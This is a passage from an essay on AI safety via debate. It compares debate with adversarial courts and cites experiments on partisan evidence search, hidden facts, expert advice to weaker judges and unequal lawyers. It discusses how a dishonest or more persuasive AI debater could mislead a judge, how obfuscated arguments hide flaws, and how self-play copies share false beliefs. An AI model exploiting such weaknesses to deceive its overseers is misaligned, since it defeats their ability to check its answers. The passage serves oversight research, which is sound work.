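In debate, both sides are also always present, because the developer runs them. In court, a party may lose by default or be unable to afford a legal database. Courts missed many false citations because nobody looked for them, so those failures are weak evidence against debate. Lawyers can easily expose an invented case by looking it up, but this tells us little about whether debate will work on the questions its proponents care about, which nobody can simply look up.

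In debate, training changes the model that made the losing argument. Judge Failla's default judgment in *Flycatcher* punished Feldman's client but did not change the AI tools Feldman had used. Debate could therefore influence AI behaviour much more than any court sanction, but it also makes the judge's biases more dangerous. A human judge who prefers long briefs may decide some cases wrongly, but a debate judge with the same preference also trains the model to write at length, as happened at DeepMind.

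### How hard partisans look for evidence

Supporters of adversarial courts have argued that opposing lawyers uncover more evidence than neutral ones. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students. Each student acted as a lawyer in the case of a man who had stabbed his friend after the friend knocked him down. The students had five chances to buy facts about the case with points. Each fact took more points than the last, and the students believed that their remaining points would affect their pay.

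Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision and said the verdict would not affect their pay. They also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when most of the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, partisans bought an average of 26 facts and neutral students bought about 20. When half or more were favourable, the differences could have been due to chance. Partisans then passed on almost nothing that would hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the same mix of favourable and unfavourable facts as they had found.

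The researchers combined the students' choices into pairs to see what a judge would have received:

| Lawyers | Facts found that favour one party | Facts presented that favour the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25% | About 25% |
| Two partisan | 25% | 36% |
| Two partisan | 50% | About 50% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25% | 33% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50% | 60% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75% | 88% |

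In the last three rows, the percentages are for the partisan's client. Two partisans made a weak case look stronger than the evidence they had found, but they did not present more facts in total than two neutral lawyers. Lind and colleagues suggest that the extra search could help correct the imbalance when the first facts the lawyers find are unrepresentative. If those facts are representative, however, the judge will underestimate the stronger side.

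This experiment tested the effect of rewarding an advocate for winning. It did not test rebuttal, because the students sat in separate cubicles and did not know what their opponents had done. It also did not measure whether either arrangement led to more accurate verdicts. If AI debaters behave like these students, the one defending the wrong answer will often search harder, and a judge who only weighs the evidence will think the question is closer than it is. This bias matters less when a single flaw can settle the dispute.

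The pairs with one partisan resemble peer review, in which an author who wants a paper accepted faces a neutral reviewer. The analogy is imperfect because reviewers rarely gather their own facts, but it suggests why a neutral reader may not be enough to offset a one-sided presentation.

The same researchers had published a related experiment in 1972 on whether two speakers could reduce a decision maker's bias. When two people presented the facts instead of one, the decision maker's earlier bias had less effect on the decision. This experiment is closer to the recent study of people judging claims about COVID-19.

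### When the opponent knows what to look for

Block and colleagues (2000) ran an experiment comparing two ways of uncovering a hidden fact. A referee had to decide between two parties, and the one who deserved to lose knew something damaging. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and treated the parties as witnesses.

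The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only the party who deserved to lose knew about the damaging fact. The adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some hint of it. An opponent with a motive to expose a lie therefore also needed some idea of what to look for.

Fabrication tests debate's assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. By analogy, opposing counsel has a clue that something is wrong when a citation does not appear in a legal database, but a peer reviewer may have no clue that a paper describes an experiment nobody carried out. A journal that suspected fabrication might learn more by demanding the original data, as an investigator would, than by adding another reviewer.

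Obfuscated arguments are harder still. Neither debater may know where the flaw is, so an investigator could question both without finding it.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, adversarial referees were more likely than inquisitorial ones to split the disputed amount equally. Shin's model predicts that referees will draw certain conclusions from what the parties have not proved, but the adversarial referees did not draw them. In a later analysis, Block and Parker found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases.

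If the judge in a debate split the reward equally whenever neither side could prove its case, honest and dishonest debaters would earn the same, so training would not favour honesty on those questions.

### Two experts and a less able judge

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran an experiment that resembles a very simple debate. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before they chose, two other participants saw the correct answer, and each announced an answer to the group. One of these experts benefited if the others got the problem right and the other if they got it wrong, but the group did not know which was which.

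People who heard both experts did better than people who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored the experts. The benefit came from cases in which both experts told the truth, because participants seemed to assume that two experts who agreed must be right. A judge in a debate can't use this rule, since the debaters have to disagree.

In another version, the experts always disagreed but could exchange reasons. This helped participants even more but did not make the experts more honest. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often helped too, and small penalties could be as effective as large ones.

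*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experiments to compare people with different SAT mathematics scores. When the experts only announced answers, people with low scores still did worse than people with high scores. This gap closed when the experts gave reasons, or when they faced penalties or verification. These changes did less to close the gap between hard and easy problems, and people who heard reasons still did worse on the hard ones.

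The results support the idea that a weak judge can learn from experts who disagree, as long as the experts explain their reasoning. But the participants were judging problems of a kind they had studied and could sometimes solve in a minute. A judge may learn much less from the experts' explanations when the subject is too difficult for the judge to understand.

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari found no such benefit from competition in another experiment. Two equally informed people with conflicting interests each sent private advice to a decision maker and could, at a cost, misreport what they knew. The decisions were no better than with one adviser. But this experiment compared two advisers with one, while Boudreau and McCubbins compared two experts with none. Debate researchers use both baselines too, so it matters which one debate has outperformed.

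Cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed scientific methods, according to *Expert Evidence*, Margaret Kovera's summary of her research. When an opposing expert pointed out flaws, jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good methods from bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is slightly more positive, stating that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes help.

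A judge who trusts both debaters less still has to choose between them, so debate works only if objections lower the judge's confidence in false claims more than in true ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, includes cross-examination among its ideas. The jury studies suggest that researchers should measure whether cross-examination improves verdicts before relying on it. Fluet and Lanzi's model, in which cross-examination without safeguards makes court decisions worse, is another reason for caution.

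### When one side has a better lawyer

Lawyers' effect on verdicts is hard to measure because clients who can choose their lawyers may also have different kinds of cases. Philadelphia provided a natural experiment. From April 1993, the city's courts assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others.

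Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the results for 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. By their formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2% of those first assigned to the public defender still had a public defender, while 15.5% of the other group had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the courts had first assigned them, because comparing defendants by their final lawyers would be misleading if those facing more serious charges were more likely to switch.

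In the group first assigned to the public defender, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the other group, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The assignment had changed who represented only 43.7% of defendants (59.2 − 15.5), so the effect of actually having a public defender was larger:

6.7 / 0.437 = 15.3 percentage points

After adjusting for differences between defendants and their cases, Anderson and Heaton put the reduction at 16 percentage points, or 62%. They also estimate that public defenders reduced expected time in prison by 24% and murder convictions by 19%, though the result for murder convictions is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Public defenders had no clear effect on whether a defendant was convicted of at least one charge.

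Public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs, with help from investigators. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee of $2,000 that covered trial preparation and the first half-day in court, so they earned nothing for extra preparation. Anderson and Heaton's interviews with judges and lawyers suggested that appointed lawyers prepared less.

Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, presumably often to lesser charges. Better negotiation may explain part of the difference, and debate has no equivalent of a plea deal. The study cannot show which lawyers' cases ended in more accurate verdicts, but it does show that the advocate can make a large difference even in very serious cases.

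Unequal resources may also affect how much each side investigates. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Information Gatekeepers*, opponents searched more when searching was cheap for them and expensive for the other side. If debaters behaved the same way, giving one of them more computing power could increase its advantage in two ways, by making its searches easier and by giving it more reason to search.

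### What unequal debaters do to a verdict

Chess ratings can illustrate what happens when debaters are unequal. Suppose defending the true answer is worth 200 rating points, and one debater is 400 points better at persuading the judge. These numbers are invented, but the usual rating formula gives these chances:

| Debaters | Chance that the true answer wins |
|---|---|
| Equal skill | 76% |
| Stronger debater defends the truth | 97% |
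| Weaker debater defends the truth | 24% |

If the stronger debater is equally likely to be on either side, the judge is right about 60% of the time, compared with 76% when the debaters are equally strong. If the stronger debater always defends the false answer, repeating the debate does not help, because the false answer still wins about three times in four.

The developer could have the debaters swap sides. The true answer would then win about 60% of the debates on average, so it should come out ahead over many pairs. A judge who knew that one debater was more persuasive could also try to allow for the difference, but would need a reliable estimate of it.

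Self-play between copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues proposed, largely avoids this problem. The copies have the same training and resources unless the developer gives one an advantage. They also have the same information, so an honest copy is more likely to have the clue that made the adversarial procedure work in the experiment by Block and colleagues.

Two copies of the same model also share its mistakes. If the model falsely believes that a medical treatment works, both copies may accept a claim that depends on that belief, just as two AI checkers can miss the same error. Opposing lawyers can be badly matched, but one may know something the other does not. Using two different models would make shared mistakes less likely, but the debaters would again differ in skill. Swapping sides would correct for some of that difference but require more debates.

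Evenly matched debaters can't overpower each other, but both can be far more capable than the judge, who may be unable to follow either of them.

### What debate could learn from courts and mediation

*Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that debate's designers can learn from courts' rules on what evidence to admit. US federal courts generally admit relevant evidence, but they exclude some that could mislead a jury. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

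According to the post, courts have long handled high-stakes disputes, so their rules may identify kinds of argument that also cause problems in debate. A developer could train debaters not to use these arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

A commenter questioned whether these rules evolved to help courts find the truth. Legal systems have other aims, and the people who changed the rules could have been wrong about which evidence misleads juries. The post's author replied that finding the truth is the stated aim of the rules and explains most of them, with a few exceptions such as attorney–client privilege, which protects the relationship between lawyers and clients even when this keeps evidence from the court.

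The reply answers the point about aims better than the point about mistakes. Courts have relied on cross-examination for centuries, yet in the jury studies it did little to help people recognise flawed science, so long use does not prove that a rule works. DeepMind's limit on the length of criticisms has better support, because the researchers saw what happened to the critic without it.

Some rules would also be much easier to enforce than others. Software can count words or check that a quotation is genuine, but a mediator applying Rule 403 has to decide how useful an argument is and how badly it might mislead the judge. If the subject is too difficult for the judge, it may also be too difficult for the mediator. An AI mediator might understand it, but the developer would then have to trust that system too.

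*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) questions whether debate should be a contest. It argues that a liar can win by being more convincing, and that a person may be unable to tell a sophisticated lie from the truth. It proposes a method based on mediation, in which AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement. It expects that following the truth will be the easiest way for capable systems to agree.

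Cooperation helps people correct some errors. Researchers can fix a mistake that a reviewer points out, and Sullivan & Cromwell corrected its motion in *Prince Global* within days of learning about the errors. But the firm had a reputation to protect, and its opponent had already told the court about the errors. Feldman received a private warning in *Flycatcher* and responded by misleading the lawyer who had sent it.

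*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* acknowledges that its method and debate are similarly vulnerable when a model is fundamentally dishonest, and it instead tests how competent models interact. Mediation could therefore help with honest mistakes and misunderstandings, but it has no clear advantage over debate when one system is trying to deceive the judge. Two systems that share a false belief could also agree on it without either being dishonest.
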